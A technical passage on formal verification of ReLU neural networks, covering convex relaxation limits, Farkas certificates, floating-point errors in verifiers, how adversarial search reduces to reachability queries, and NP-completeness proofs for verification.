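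No choice of slope can raise the bound above −0.15, because that is the minimum of the triangle relaxation. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a large family of fast methods has this limit. It then measured how far these methods fall short of the limit, using more than 22 CPU-years to solve the relaxation exactly for digit and photograph classifiers. The exact solutions improved only slightly on Wong and Kolter's bounds. The distances at which a gradient-based attack found adversarial inputs were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the distances proven safe. Some of that gap could come from a weak attack, but the exact solutions also left much of the gap to the error rates that mixed-integer programs had established.

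The limit applies to methods that relax each activation separately, as a function of s alone. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes inequalities for single neurons that are stronger than the triangle relaxation. Branch and bound also gets past the limit, by splitting a query into parts and computing new bounds for each. In the second network, fixing the mode of the ReLU with input x + 0.5 is enough to show that the margin is positive. If this ReLU is active, the margin is 0.1 − x + 2z₁, which is at least 0.1 because z₁ ≥ x and z₁ ≥ 0. If it is inactive, the margin is at least 0.6.

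According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the best current tools combine branch and bound with fast linear bounds computed on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN won again, with 1,982 proofs of absence in the main track. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that uses an attack and similar bounds but never splits a query, produced 544. Splitting explains only part of the difference, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and entered fewer benchmarks. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 1,947 proofs.

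### Certificates of absence

Anyone can check a witness by running the network on it. A claim that no adversarial input exists needs a different kind of evidence. For a linear program, this evidence is a list of multipliers known as a *Farkas certificate*. Write the constraints as Av ≤ b, where v contains all the variables. The system has no solution exactly when there is a vector y with

y ≥ 0, yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

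Multiplying each inequality by its entry in y and adding the results then cancels every variable and leaves 0 ≤ yᵀb, which is false.

For the first example network at ε = 1.75, the restriction contains the constraints x ≥ −1.75 (equivalently, −x ≤ 1.75) and x ≤ −2. Adding them, with multiplier 1 for each and 0 for all other constraints, gives 0 ≤ −0.25. This correctly certifies that the restriction is infeasible, but x = 1.5 is still an adversarial input within the radius. The constraint x ≤ −2 comes from the margin formula x + 2, which holds only where h₁ is active and h₂ is inactive, so the certificate applies only to that region.

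*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) stores each certificate with the ReLU modes it assumes, which makes this limitation explicit. The certificate proves that any solution must violate at least one of those modes. At x = 1.5, h₂ is indeed active.

At ε = 1.25, a proof for all permitted inputs can consist of two certificates, since h₁ is always active:

- If h₂ is inactive, −x ≤ 1.25 and x ≤ −2 add up to 0 ≤ −0.75.
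- If h₂ is active, a margin of zero or less requires −6x ≤ −9. Adding six times x ≤ 1.25 gives 0 ≤ −1.5.

The relaxation needs only one certificate, because its constraints hold in both regions:

| Constraint | Source | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| x − 7·h₂ ≤ −2 | margin zero or less | 1 |
| −0.1x + h₂ ≤ 0.125 | triangle | 7 |
| −x ≤ 1.25 | radius | 0.3 |

The weighted sum is again 0 ≤ −0.75. This proof also relies on the bounds l = −2.25 and u = 0.25. In a deep network, such bounds must also be proved. Gokavarapu proves them with further lists of multipliers that derive each bound from the other constraints.

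When the relaxation is too weak, the proof becomes a tree. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), the tree mirrors the verifier's search, with a split into cases at each branching point and a Farkas certificate at the end of each branch. Each certificate is easy to check, but there may be very many. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that for the verifier Marabou, the number of splits, and so the proof size, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

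Gokavarapu's checker uses exact fractions, so rounding errors in the solver that found the multipliers do not affect the validity of its check. It accepts a certificate only if all three conditions on y hold exactly. However, the proof applies to a network that computes with real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds its results.

### Wrong "robust" verdicts

Most verifiers also calculate in floating-point arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, adjusted the brightness of reference images so that they could find inputs that contradicted the verdicts of two verifiers. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, found such inputs using unaltered test images.

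Jin and colleagues moved each image in tiny steps along the direction given by the network's local affine map until the label changed. They then tested whether a verifier would certify the distance covered. A sound verifier cannot certify it, because an adversarial input lies at exactly that distance.

| Verifier | Network | Wrongly certified |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | one hidden neuron | 53 of 2,078 (2.6%) |
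| Mixed-integer solver | 100 hidden neurons | 1,531 of 9,671 (16%) |
| Mixed-integer solver | 100 hidden neurons, positive weights only | 5,108 of 8,406 (61%) |

These figures probably overstate how often the verifiers were wrong, because the researchers measured the distances in floating-point arithmetic, and some adversarial inputs may have been slightly outside the certified radius. When they repeated the attack on linear classifiers with a guaranteed upper limit on the distance, the highest success rate for any classifier of handwritten digits fell from 23% to 0.16%. They did not run this stricter test on neural networks. The attack also searches only at the edge of the certified radius, so its success rates do not apply to adversarial inputs well inside it.

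Jin and colleagues show that no fixed reduction of the reported radius is safe, because the rounding error depends on the size of the numbers and on the number of operations. In one contrived linear classifier, the error reached about 1,000. Interval arithmetic is a sound alternative that replaces every number with an interval certain to contain the exact value. The verifier then reports the lower end of the final interval. This reduced the attack's success rate to zero for random linear classifiers.

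False proofs also have sources other than rounding. Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 cases they had constructed to be robust. Three verifiers wrongly reported an adversarial input, in eight cases altogether, mostly because of numerical tolerances. This test could not reveal a wrong "robust" verdict because every case was robust, but the researchers found one when they separately tested cases with a known adversarial input.

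The cause was a programming error. One routine in a popular verifier checked several wrong labels in turn but returned only the answer for the last. If an earlier label was reachable but the last was not, the verifier reported that the network was robust. The developers have since corrected the error.

In most benchmarks, such a false proof is discovered only if another tool finds an adversarial input. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with 26 networks trained to contain 206 known adversarial inputs that ordinary attacks tend to miss. The 2026 competition included 60 queries from a version of this benchmark.

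In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools had at least one result marked as incorrect. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94 and a new tool, Agate, had 955. These counts do not show how often tools wrongly reported that no adversarial input exists, because they also include missing or invalid witnesses, which in Agate's case came from a late programming error.

The organisers also changed how they check witnesses. Previously, an input could count as a witness if it violated the constraints by no more than a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both be accepted. Now the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output violates its constraints by at most 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but its answer no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof. For example, if a network's lowest margin is 0.00005, an input with that margin does not count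 against a correct proof of robustness. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to submit a checkable proof whenever they report that no witness exists.

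## In what sense adversarial search is a special case

Lomuscio and Maganti compare their method with the 2016 linear program in a short passage on related work. It contains three claims:

- Finding adversarial inputs is a special case of reachability, with an input set tied to one specific input.
- The 2016 encoding is "tailored to adversarial inputs" and cannot be applied to reachability.
- The reachability formulation is therefore more general.

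The passage contains no argument for them beyond these statements. To test the claim that one problem is a special case of the other, it is enough to write the first in the form of the second.

### Writing the search as a reachability query

A targeted search with reference input x*, radius ε and target label p becomes the query with

I = {x : −ε ≤ xⱼ − x*ⱼ ≤ ε for every entry j},

O = {y : yₚ ≥ yᵣ for every label r other than p}.

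An input in I whose scores lie in O is an adversarial input with label p, so the answer is yes exactly when such an input exists. Both sets are polyhedral, so Lomuscio and Maganti's encoding applies without change. For images of 784 pixels and ten labels, I is defined by 1,568 inequalities and O by nine. In the small network with x* = 0 and ε = 1.75, I is the interval from −1.75 to 1.75, and O contains the score pairs in which B is at least as high as A. The input x = 1.5 lies in I and gives both scores the value 3.5, which is in O, so the answer is yes.

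Lomuscio and Maganti mention only the restriction on the input set, but the translation also restricts the output set O, which is defined only by comparisons between scores, without constants. The cart-pole specifications do not have this form, because they require one output to exceed the other by 100 or by 10.

Their input sets, however, are closer to those of an adversarial search than they look. The second cart-pole query, for example, gives each of the four inputs its own range, which defines a box. Rescaling each input turns this box into an L∞ ball around its centre. When I is a bounded box, the two problems therefore differ mainly in O.

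Later work mostly agrees with the classification. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, describe robustness around one input as a safety property that concerns the reachability of outputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines verification as a search for an input in a given set whose output violates a given property, and calls local robustness the most widely studied such property. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, treat robustness and reachability as separate classes, depending on whether a property concerns the predicted label or the output values. The difference is only in naming, because a condition on the label is also a condition on the output values.

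### Any wrong label, the nearest input and round neighbourhoods

An untargeted search accepts any wrong label, so its output set is a union of sets, one for each wrong label. This union is not convex. Suppose the correct label scores 1 in two outputs, while two wrong labels score 2 and −5 in the first and −5 and 2 in the second. Both outputs are misclassifications, but at their midpoint both wrong labels score −1.5 and the correct label has the highest score.

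One query for each wrong label solves the problem. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, instead join the wrong labels with "or" in a single query for their solver Reluplex, which handles linear constraints and ReLUs. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) moves the "or" into the network with a max-pooling unit. Applied here, the unit outputs the largest lead of any wrong label over the correct one, and O becomes the set of numbers that are zero or more. Since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), Lomuscio and Maganti's encoding can represent this unit too, with eight additional ReLUs for nine wrong labels.

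The search for the *nearest* adversarial input returns a distance instead of a yes or no. As the radius grows, the answer to the reachability query changes from no to yes once, at the pointwise robustness ρ. Katz and colleagues point out that a binary search over the radius can therefore find ρ to any desired precision. For the small network, queries at radii 1, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.375 return no, yes, no and no, so ρ is above 1.375 and at most 1.5. If the search starts with the interval from 0 to 2, ten queries narrow it to a width of about 0.002.

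*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) applies such a search to ten images of handwritten digits, with nine target labels each. The Carlini-Wagner attack supplied a first adversarial input, and Reluplex then searched for closer ones. When Reluplex timed out, the researchers kept the smallest distance found, which is an upper bound on the true minimum.

A solver that can optimise does not need this series of queries. It can minimise the distance t, as in the 2016 program, under Lomuscio and Maganti's constraints. The search for the nearest adversarial input therefore uses the same constraints as reachability, but it is an optimisation problem, not a reachability query.

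Lomuscio and Maganti's definition of reachability allows any input set, so adversarial search within a Euclidean ball is still a special case. The theorem for their encoding, however, requires polyhedral sets, and no finite list of linear inequalities describes a Euclidean ball in two or more dimensions. The L₁ ball has flat sides, so it meets this requirement. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) notes the same limitation in Reluplex, which handles L∞, and L₁ with an extension, but does not easily generalise to other distances.

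Polyhedral queries can still give partial answers for a Euclidean ball. In n dimensions, a Euclidean ball of radius ε lies inside the L∞ ball of radius ε and contains the L∞ ball of radius ε/√n, which is ε/28 for 784 pixels. If the larger L∞ ball contains no adversarial input, neither does the Euclidean ball. Any adversarial input found in the smaller L∞ ball also lies in the Euclidean ball. If the larger L∞ ball contains an adversarial input but the smaller one does not, the queries may not settle whether the Euclidean ball contains one.

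The encoding can handle some input sets that are not polyhedral, although its definition covers only polyhedral ones. For example, the Reuters network in Lomuscio and Maganti's experiments takes binary inputs, which form a set of separate points. Their mixed-integer program can require each of these inputs to be 0 or 1. It could restrict pixels to whole numbers in the same way, which a linear program cannot do.

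### Comparing two inputs

All of these searches keep one input fixed. A stronger requirement would be that any two inputs within distance ε of each other, anywhere in the input space, receive the same label. A network that uses more than one label on a connected region cannot meet this requirement because, as *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) explains, some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to a border between labels.

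Katz and colleagues therefore define *global robustness* in terms of scores. In a region D, similar inputs must have similar scores:

for all x and x′ in D, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies |N(x)ᵣ − N(x′)ᵣ| < η for every label r.

This condition links two runs of the network N, so a single pair (I, O) for N cannot express it. Two copies of N placed side by side can express it, because they form a larger ReLU network that maps (x, x′) to (N(x), N(x′)). The input set contains all pairs (x, x′) from D in which x and x′ differ by at most ε, and the output set contains all pairs of score vectors in which N(x)ᵣ exceeds N(x′)ᵣ by at least η. One query for each label is enough, because swapping x and x′ covers the case where N(x′)ᵣ is larger.

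For example, consider the margin of the small network, with D the interval from −3 to 3 and ε = 0.5. The steepest slope of the margin is −6, so inputs at most 0.5 apart can differ in margin by at most 3. For η = 3, the query has the witness x = 2 and x′ = 2.5, with margins −3 and −6. For η = 3.1, no witness exists. Global robustness is thus a reachability query about the doubled network, not an adversarial search around one input of the original network.

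The same construction works for two different networks that receive the same input. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the term *equivalence* for the requirement that their outputs be similar. This requirement is useful for checking that a compressed network still behaves like the original.

Global robustness is harder to prove in practice. The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, and a large region D leaves more of them unstable than a small ball does. In 2017 Reluplex could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. Katz and colleagues proposed a compromise that compares each nearby input only with x*. The scores of x* are known, so one copy of the network is enough. Those scores appear as constants in the definition of the output set, and a violation need not change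 the label.

They tested this version on a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, at five inputs with a radius of 0.018. At one input, Reluplex found a violation of the limit η = 0.01 in 5 seconds, but it took 38,161 seconds (more than ten hours) on a single machine to prove that the scores there stay within η = 0.03.

Presenting the two copies to a solver as one ordinary network also hides the fact that they are the same network. Roy and colleagues explain that users of the earlier query language VNN-LIB 1.0 had to merge the copies into one file, which prevented solvers from sharing bounds between them. In version 2.0, users can declare the copies to be the same network by using "equal-to".

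Fukuda and colleagues use this connection in their tool SABRE, which tracks the difference between each ReLU's values in the two copies. If a ReLU's input is larger by d in one copy, its output in that copy is larger by 0 to d. Knowing the sign of the difference therefore tightens the bounds, and SABRE splits queries by this sign instead of by the modes of individual ReLUs.

The tests used 817 global robustness problems on networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons. RaVeN, an earlier method that does not split queries, solved 115 of them, and SABRE solved another 204. Two versions that split on individual ReLUs solved 93 and 98 beyond RaVeN's 115, although both did better than SABRE on the CIFAR photographs. Neither RaVeN nor SABRE solved the remaining 498 problems. For the image networks, the region D was a small box around one image, extending at most 12/256 of the brightness range in each direction,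 so a proof covers only images in that box.

### Which 2016 encoding cannot be applied

Bastani and colleagues formulate two sets of constraints, so the claim that the 2016 encoding cannot be applied to reachability must be assessed separately for each. The first is the exact system, which has an either-or constraint for every ReLU, and the second is the linear program, which keeps only the alternative from each that holds at x*.

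In the exact system, only the distance limit and the output inequalities are specific to adversarial inputs. Replacing them with the inequalities for I and O gives a system that has a solution exactly when O is reachable from I. Bastani and colleagues did not take this step, but they named properties beyond robustness as future work. Lomuscio and Maganti used binary variables to give the same either-or constraints to a solver, which made the exact system solvable in practice for small networks without requiring a different description of the network.

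The linear program does need a reference input, because it takes its activation pattern from there. A reachability query does not come with one, but any point of I can serve:

1. Choose a point in I, run the network on it and record the activation pattern.
2. Combine the inequalities of its linear region with those for I and O.
3. Solve the resulting linear program with the constant objective 0.

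As in an adversarial search, this is a one-sided test unless the region contains all of I.

For the earlier query of whether the small network's margin can be −5 or less on [−3, 3], the linear program is infeasible from the reference point x = 0, but from x = 2, in the next region, it finds every solution. A point drawn uniformly from I lands in this region with probability one third, so at least one of ten independent draws lands there with probability about 98%. This probability is high because I contains only two regions of nonzero width. *Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling* (2022) also samples inputs and solves one linear program for each, but to optimise a general objective.

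Lomuscio and Maganti are therefore right that the linear program cannot decide every reachability query. But it cannot decide every adversarial search either, since for x* = 0 and ε = 1.75 it misses the adversarial input x = 1.5. Both failures result from fixing the activation pattern, not from a special feature of adversarial inputs. The program is tailored to adversarial search to the extent that such a search supplies a natural reference input and some reason to look near it.

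Their conclusion that reachability is the more general formulation is correct for queries about a given network with polyhedral sets. Every targeted L∞ search is such a query, but some of these queries, such as the cart-pole specifications, are not targeted L∞ searches. This follows from the translation alone, not from any weakness in the 2016 program. The difference in generality largely disappears, however, if one may alter the network.

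### Turning a general query into an adversarial search

Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, wanted to use fast adversarial attacks to find violations of general properties. Such attacks look for a change of label, so the researchers add layers to the network until a violation of the property appears as a change of label. Their algorithm works as follows:

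1. Negate the property and write the result as alternatives joined by "or", each consisting of linear inequalities joined by "and". Every alternative describes one kind of violation and gets its own altered network.
2. Find the lowest value aⱼ and the highest value bⱼ that the alternative allows for each input. Put a layer in front of the network that computes xⱼ = aⱼ + (bⱼ − aⱼ)uⱼ, where the new input uⱼ runs from 0 to 1.
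3. Carry x past the original network, so that the layers added behind it receive both the outputs and the inputs.
4. Collect these values in a vector v. For each remaining inequality cᵀv ≤ d, add a unit that computes ReLU(cᵀv − d). It outputs zero if the inequality holds and a positive number if it does not.
5. Use the sum of these units as the score for "no violation", and the constant 0 as the score for "violation".

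The sum is zero exactly when all inequalities of the alternative hold, that is, when the input violates the original property. The property therefore holds if and only if the sum is positive for every permitted u in every altered network. The permitted inputs form a cube in which each coordinate ranges from 0 to 1. This cube is the L∞ ball of radius 0.5 around its midpoint, so the search for a violation is formally an adversarial search around the midpoint. If the midpoint itself violates the property, no search is needed.

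The result has only the mathematical form of a search for an imperceptible change to a correctly classified image, because the midpoint need not be a meaningful input and the radius covers the whole permitted range.

The construction also depends on how one treats ties. The sum is never negative, so the score for "violation" can equal the other score but never exceed it. An attack that requires a strictly higher score would therefore never succeed. For the random testing tool TensorFuzz, Shriver and colleagues explicitly count a tie as a violation.

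Their main example is DroNet, a network that steers a drone. It receives a greyscale image of 200 × 200 pixels and outputs a steering angle S and a probability P of collision. The property requires the angle to stay between −5° and 5° whenever P is at most 0.1. Its negation has two alternatives, a sharp turn in the negative direction or one in the positive direction, each with P at most 0.1. The scores for "no violation" in the two altered networks are

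ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(S + 5) and ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(5 − S).

For P = 0.04 and S = −7, the first sum is zero, so there is a violation. For P = 0.3 and S = −3, the first sum is 0.2 + 2 = 2.2. The pixels already run from 0 to 1, so the layer in front leaves them unchanged.

An angle of exactly −5° satisfies the property, but the first sum treats it as a violation. The algorithm avoids this by replacing S < −5 with S ≤ d, where d is the largest number below −5 that the computer can represent. Shriver and colleagues acknowledge that their proof of equivalence relies on such a number, which exists in floating-point arithmetic but not in the real numbers. The problem does not arise for Lomuscio and Maganti's output sets if all their inequalities are non-strict.

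### How well the reduction worked

Shriver and colleagues first checked which published properties the algorithm can express. The algorithm completely covered 16 of 17 benchmark sets, and the exception was a cruise-control property about behaviour over time. Their software handled 13 sets completely and two in part, because it accepts only boxes and unions of boxes as input regions. The algorithm itself also accepts conditions that link several inputs, such as a limit on the difference between the changes to neighbouring pixels.

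They then compared five adversarial attacks and TensorFuzz with verifiers that search for violations or prove their absence. Each tool had one hour per problem. The table shows how many violations each group found on three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Problems | Verifiers | Attacks and TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car (DAVE) | 100 | 33 | 82 |
| Handwritten digits | 20 | 17 | 20 |
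| DroNet | 10 | 0 | 10 |

On the steering benchmark, the attacks found every violation that the verifiers found, and 49 more. Verifiers performed best on the small ACAS Xu networks, but even there the attacks and TensorFuzz added three more violations. Across all benchmarks, the median time to find a violation was 16 seconds. On the steering benchmark, it rose only from 20.2 seconds for a network with 10,277 neurons to 20.7 seconds for one with 82,669. However, one of the attacks, DeepFool, found 44 violations on the smaller network and none on the larger.

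These results show that the reduction makes attacks useful for properties they could not previously address. They are weaker evidence of how attacks and verifiers compare today, because the verifiers dated from 2017 and 2018, and the zero for DroNet occurred because they did not support its architecture. A failed attack also does not prove that a property holds.

The reduction is also useful for verifiers, because some accept only one form of property. MIPVerify, for example, requires a robustness property, while Reluplex requires a reachability property. Shriver and colleagues therefore built the reduction into the software framework DNNV. According to DNNV's *Property Reduction*, the same altered network works for both, and only the final requirement changes, from "the first score exceeds the second" to "the first output is greater than 0". Together with network simplifications, the reduction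 raised the share of benchmarks that verifiers could handle from 30% to 74%.

### The reduction and the one-region program

For the query "margin ≤ −5 on [−3, 3]", the layer in front of the small network computes x = 6u − 3. The margin m has to satisfy a single inequality, so one additional unit is enough:

q = ReLU(m + 5).

The altered network has the scores q and 0, and a violation occurs where q is zero. At the midpoint u = 0.5 (x = 0), the margin is 2 and q is 7. At u = 11/12 (x = 2.5), the margin is −6 and q is zero. The violation nearest the midpoint is at u = 8/9 (x = 7/3), a distance of 7/18. This is less than 0.5, so the answer to the adversarial search is yes, as it should be.

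In the altered network, the one-region linear program must fix the state of one more ReLU. From x = 0 the program is infeasible with or without the alteration. From x = 2 the feasible inputs of the direct program are those from 7/3 to 3. In the altered network the margin at x = 2 is −3, so the new unit is active and its region requires m + 5 ≥ 0, while a violation requires m + 5 ≤ 0. Only m = −5 satisfies both, so the only solution is x = 7/3.

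Losing the other solutions does no harm here. More generally, suppose the reference input violates exactly one inequality of O and the direct program has a solution in the same region. Every inequality that holds at the reference input also holds along the line segment from that input to the solution, and the violated one becomes an equality at some point on the segment. At that point every added unit outputs zero without having changed its mode, so the program for the altered network also has a solution.

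The argument fails if the reference input violates two inequalities. Both added units are then active, and their region requires cᵀv ≥ d for each. A violation of the property requires both units to output zero, so both inequalities must be equalities at the same input, and such an input may not exist.

Consider a network with one input x from 0 to 3 and the outputs 1 − x and 2 − x, and let O require both outputs to be zero or less. The network has no ReLUs, so it is a single affine map, and the direct linear program correctly finds the solutions from x = 2 to x = 3. The reduction adds the score

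ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(2 − x).

At the reference input x = 0, the outputs are 1 and 2, and both added units are active. Leaving out the rescaling of the input, the one-region program for the altered network requires

- 0 ≤ x ≤ 3;
- 1 − x ≥ 0 and 2 − x ≥ 0;
- (1 − x) + (2 − x) ≤ 0.

The second line requires x to be at most 1 and the third requires it to be at least 1.5, so the program is infeasible, although writing O into the original program would have given the right answer. The midpoint x = 1.5 happens to be a better reference input. It violates only the second inequality, and the program started there finds x = 2.

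A different final layer does not remove the problem. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) combines output conditions with max-pooling instead of a sum of ReLUs. In this example the larger output is always 2 − x, so a program that fixes the position of the maximum finds the solutions from x = 2. But if the outputs are 3 − 2x and 2 − x, the first is larger at x = 0 but only stays larger up to x = 1. It is above zero throughout that range, so the program again misses the solutions from x = 2 onwards. A complete method would find a witness in every version because it also examines inputs with other activation patterns.

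## Why the narrower question is still hard

A targeted search in an L∞ ball is a reachability query with special input and output sets. Both the general query and the adversarial search are NP-complete, so these restrictions do not make the problem easier in the worst case.

### What NP-completeness means

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how fast the time to solve them grows with input size. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains the problems where every yes answer has a short *certificate*, evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding a certificate may take far longer than checking it.

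The standard example is *3-SAT*. An instance is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each joining three *literals* with "or". A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. Checking one assignment takes a single pass through the list, but n variables have 2ⁿ assignments.

A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. The usual proof of hardness translates every 3-SAT formula into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. If P and NP differ, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, though many instances can still be easy.

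### The activation pattern as a certificate

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) published a proof that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021) found flaws in both the argument for membership in NP and the argument for NP-hardness, and repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

The first half of the proof must show that reachability is in NP. Katz and colleagues used an input that satisfies the constraints as the certificate, and verified it by running the network and checking the result. But this check is fast only if the input has reasonably few digits, and they gave no argument that such an input exists whenever the constraints can be satisfied.

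Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which is short because it takes one bit per ReLU. To check a pattern, one fixes the ReLU modes to match it, adds the inequalities for I and O, and solves the resulting linear program. If the program is feasible, its solution contains a witness, and the pattern of any witness passes the check. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so reachability is in NP. The argument also closes the original gap, because a feasible linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution with a polynomially bounded number of digits.

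The linear program of Bastani and colleagues runs this check only for the pattern of the reference input. A failure rules out only that pattern, just as one unsuccessful assignment does not show that a formula is unsatisfiable.

A certificate of this kind exists only for a yes answer. Deciding that no witness exists is complete for the complementary class, co-NP. Unless NP and co-NP are equal, which few researchers expect, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness in any proof format.

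Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, traces the pattern argument to Sontag's 1985 theorem about statements built from linear inequalities, "there is" and "for all". Reachability is the simplest case, because it only concerns whether a suitable input exists. Global robustness is the same kind of case, since a violation is a pair of inputs. By contrast, detecting a backdoor means deciding whether there is a patch that forces a given label on *all* images. Wurm proves this problem complete for the next level of difficulty above NP if the patch's pixel values come from a finite list. The pattern argument also requires the weights to be known. If hardware faults may change them, the constraints multiply unknown weights by unknown values, so fixing the activation pattern no longer leaves a linear program.

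The choice of distance also matters for adversarial searches. Wurm (2024) finds in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that with piecewise linear activations and the L₁ or L∞ distance, most robustness problems are in P or at most in NP.

A network with k ReLUs has at most 2ᵏ activation patterns, so solving at most 2ᵏ linear programs, one per pattern, answers any reachability query. If k is bounded by a constant, 2ᵏ is too, and reachability can be solved in polynomial time however many inputs the network has. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the number of ReLUs makes the problem hard.

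### The flaw in the translation from 3-SAT

The second half of the proof turns a formula into a network. Katz and colleagues represent each variable by an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true, and a negated variable by 1 − x. For a clause whose literals have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

Each clause has a value of 1 if at least one of its three literals is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The output is the sum of these values, so a formula with n clauses is satisfiable if the output can reach n.

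The translation works only if the inputs stay close to 0 or 1. If every input is 0.5, the three literals of each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause outputs 1, whatever the formula. To exclude such inputs, Katz and colleagues added neurons that compute

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for a very small number ε and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. As Sälzer and Lange point out, every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement. For ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, for instance, the result is 0. The printed construction would therefore declare every formula satisfiable.

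Sälzer and Lange instead require ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ to be zero, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues also corrected this half, in a different way, in a 2021 journal version, which still lacked a bound on the number of digits.

Sälzer and Lange then show that the problem is already hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number). According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), verification is also NP-hard for ReLU networks with only four neurons per layer, even if a fixed gap separates the outputs of yes and no instances.

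### A hard search around one input

In Sälzer and Lange's construction with one hidden layer, each input can range from 0 to 1, so the input region is the L∞ ball of radius ½ around the centre of the unit box. For n variables, the output is 0 at the centre and reaches its highest possible value, n/2, somewhere in the box if and only if the formula is satisfiable. Searching for an input that reaches n/2 is already an adversarial search around the centre, but the answer depends on whether the output equals n/2 exactly.

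Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a construction that leaves room on both sides of the threshold. It uses one input per variable and four ReLUs per clause (in what follows, m is the number of clauses, not the margin):

1. Each literal has the value ℓ = x for a plain variable and ℓ = 1 − x for a negated one.
2. For each of the clause's three literals, one ReLU computes ReLU(ℓ − ½). It enters the output with weight 2/3.
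3. A fourth ReLU computes ReLU(L − ⅓), where L is the average of the three literal values. It enters the output with weight −1.
4. The output g is the sum over all clauses.

Every input is 0 or 1 at a corner of the box, so each corner is a truth assignment. A clause's contribution there depends only on how many of its literals are true.

| True literals | First three ReLUs, weighted | Fourth ReLU, weighted | Clause total |
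|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

The fourth ReLU thus cancels the surplus from additional true literals. If an assignment leaves u clauses false, the output at its corner is (m − u)/3.

Inputs between 0 and 1 cannot do better. Let δ be the distance from an input to the nearer of 0 and 1. The weighted ReLU of a literal then equals (ℓ − δ)/3, as one can check separately for ℓ above and below ½. If D is the sum of the three distances in a clause, the clause contributes

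min(L, ⅓) − D/3.

Now round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1, with ½ going up. A clause that is true after rounding contributes ⅓ at the corner, and the formula never allows more than that. If a clause is false after rounding, each of its literal values was equal to its distance δ, so L = D/3 and the clause contributed at most 0, its value at the corner. Rounding therefore never lowers any clause's contribution, and the maximum of g over the whole box is

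(m − unsatisfied)/3,

where "unsatisfied" is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

At the centre, every literal equals ½. The first three ReLUs of each clause output 0 and the fourth outputs ½ − ⅓ = 1/6, so g = −m/6.

Soltanalian sets the threshold at 19m/60. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The maximum of g is m/3, or 20m/60, for a satisfiable formula and at most 18m/60 for the other kind. The threshold lies halfway between these two values.

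To obtain a classifier, let label A have the constant score 19m/60 and label B the score g. At the centre, A's score exceeds B's by 19m/60 + m/6 = 29m/60. With the centre as the reference input and ε = ½, an adversarial input exists if and only if the formula is satisfiable. A fast algorithm for finding adversarial inputs would therefore solve an NP-hard problem.

Two formulas from Soltanalian's experiments show that a network's output at the centre does not determine whether it has an adversarial input. The first formula consists of all eight clauses that can be formed from three variables, each either plain or negated. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the maximum of g is 7/3, or about 2.33. The second formula replaces "a or b or c" with a copy of another clause. Setting all three variables to false then satisfies every clause, and the maximum rises to 8/3, or about 2.67.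 The threshold is about 2.53, so only the second network has an adversarial input, although both networks have 32 ReLUs and output −4/3 at the centre.

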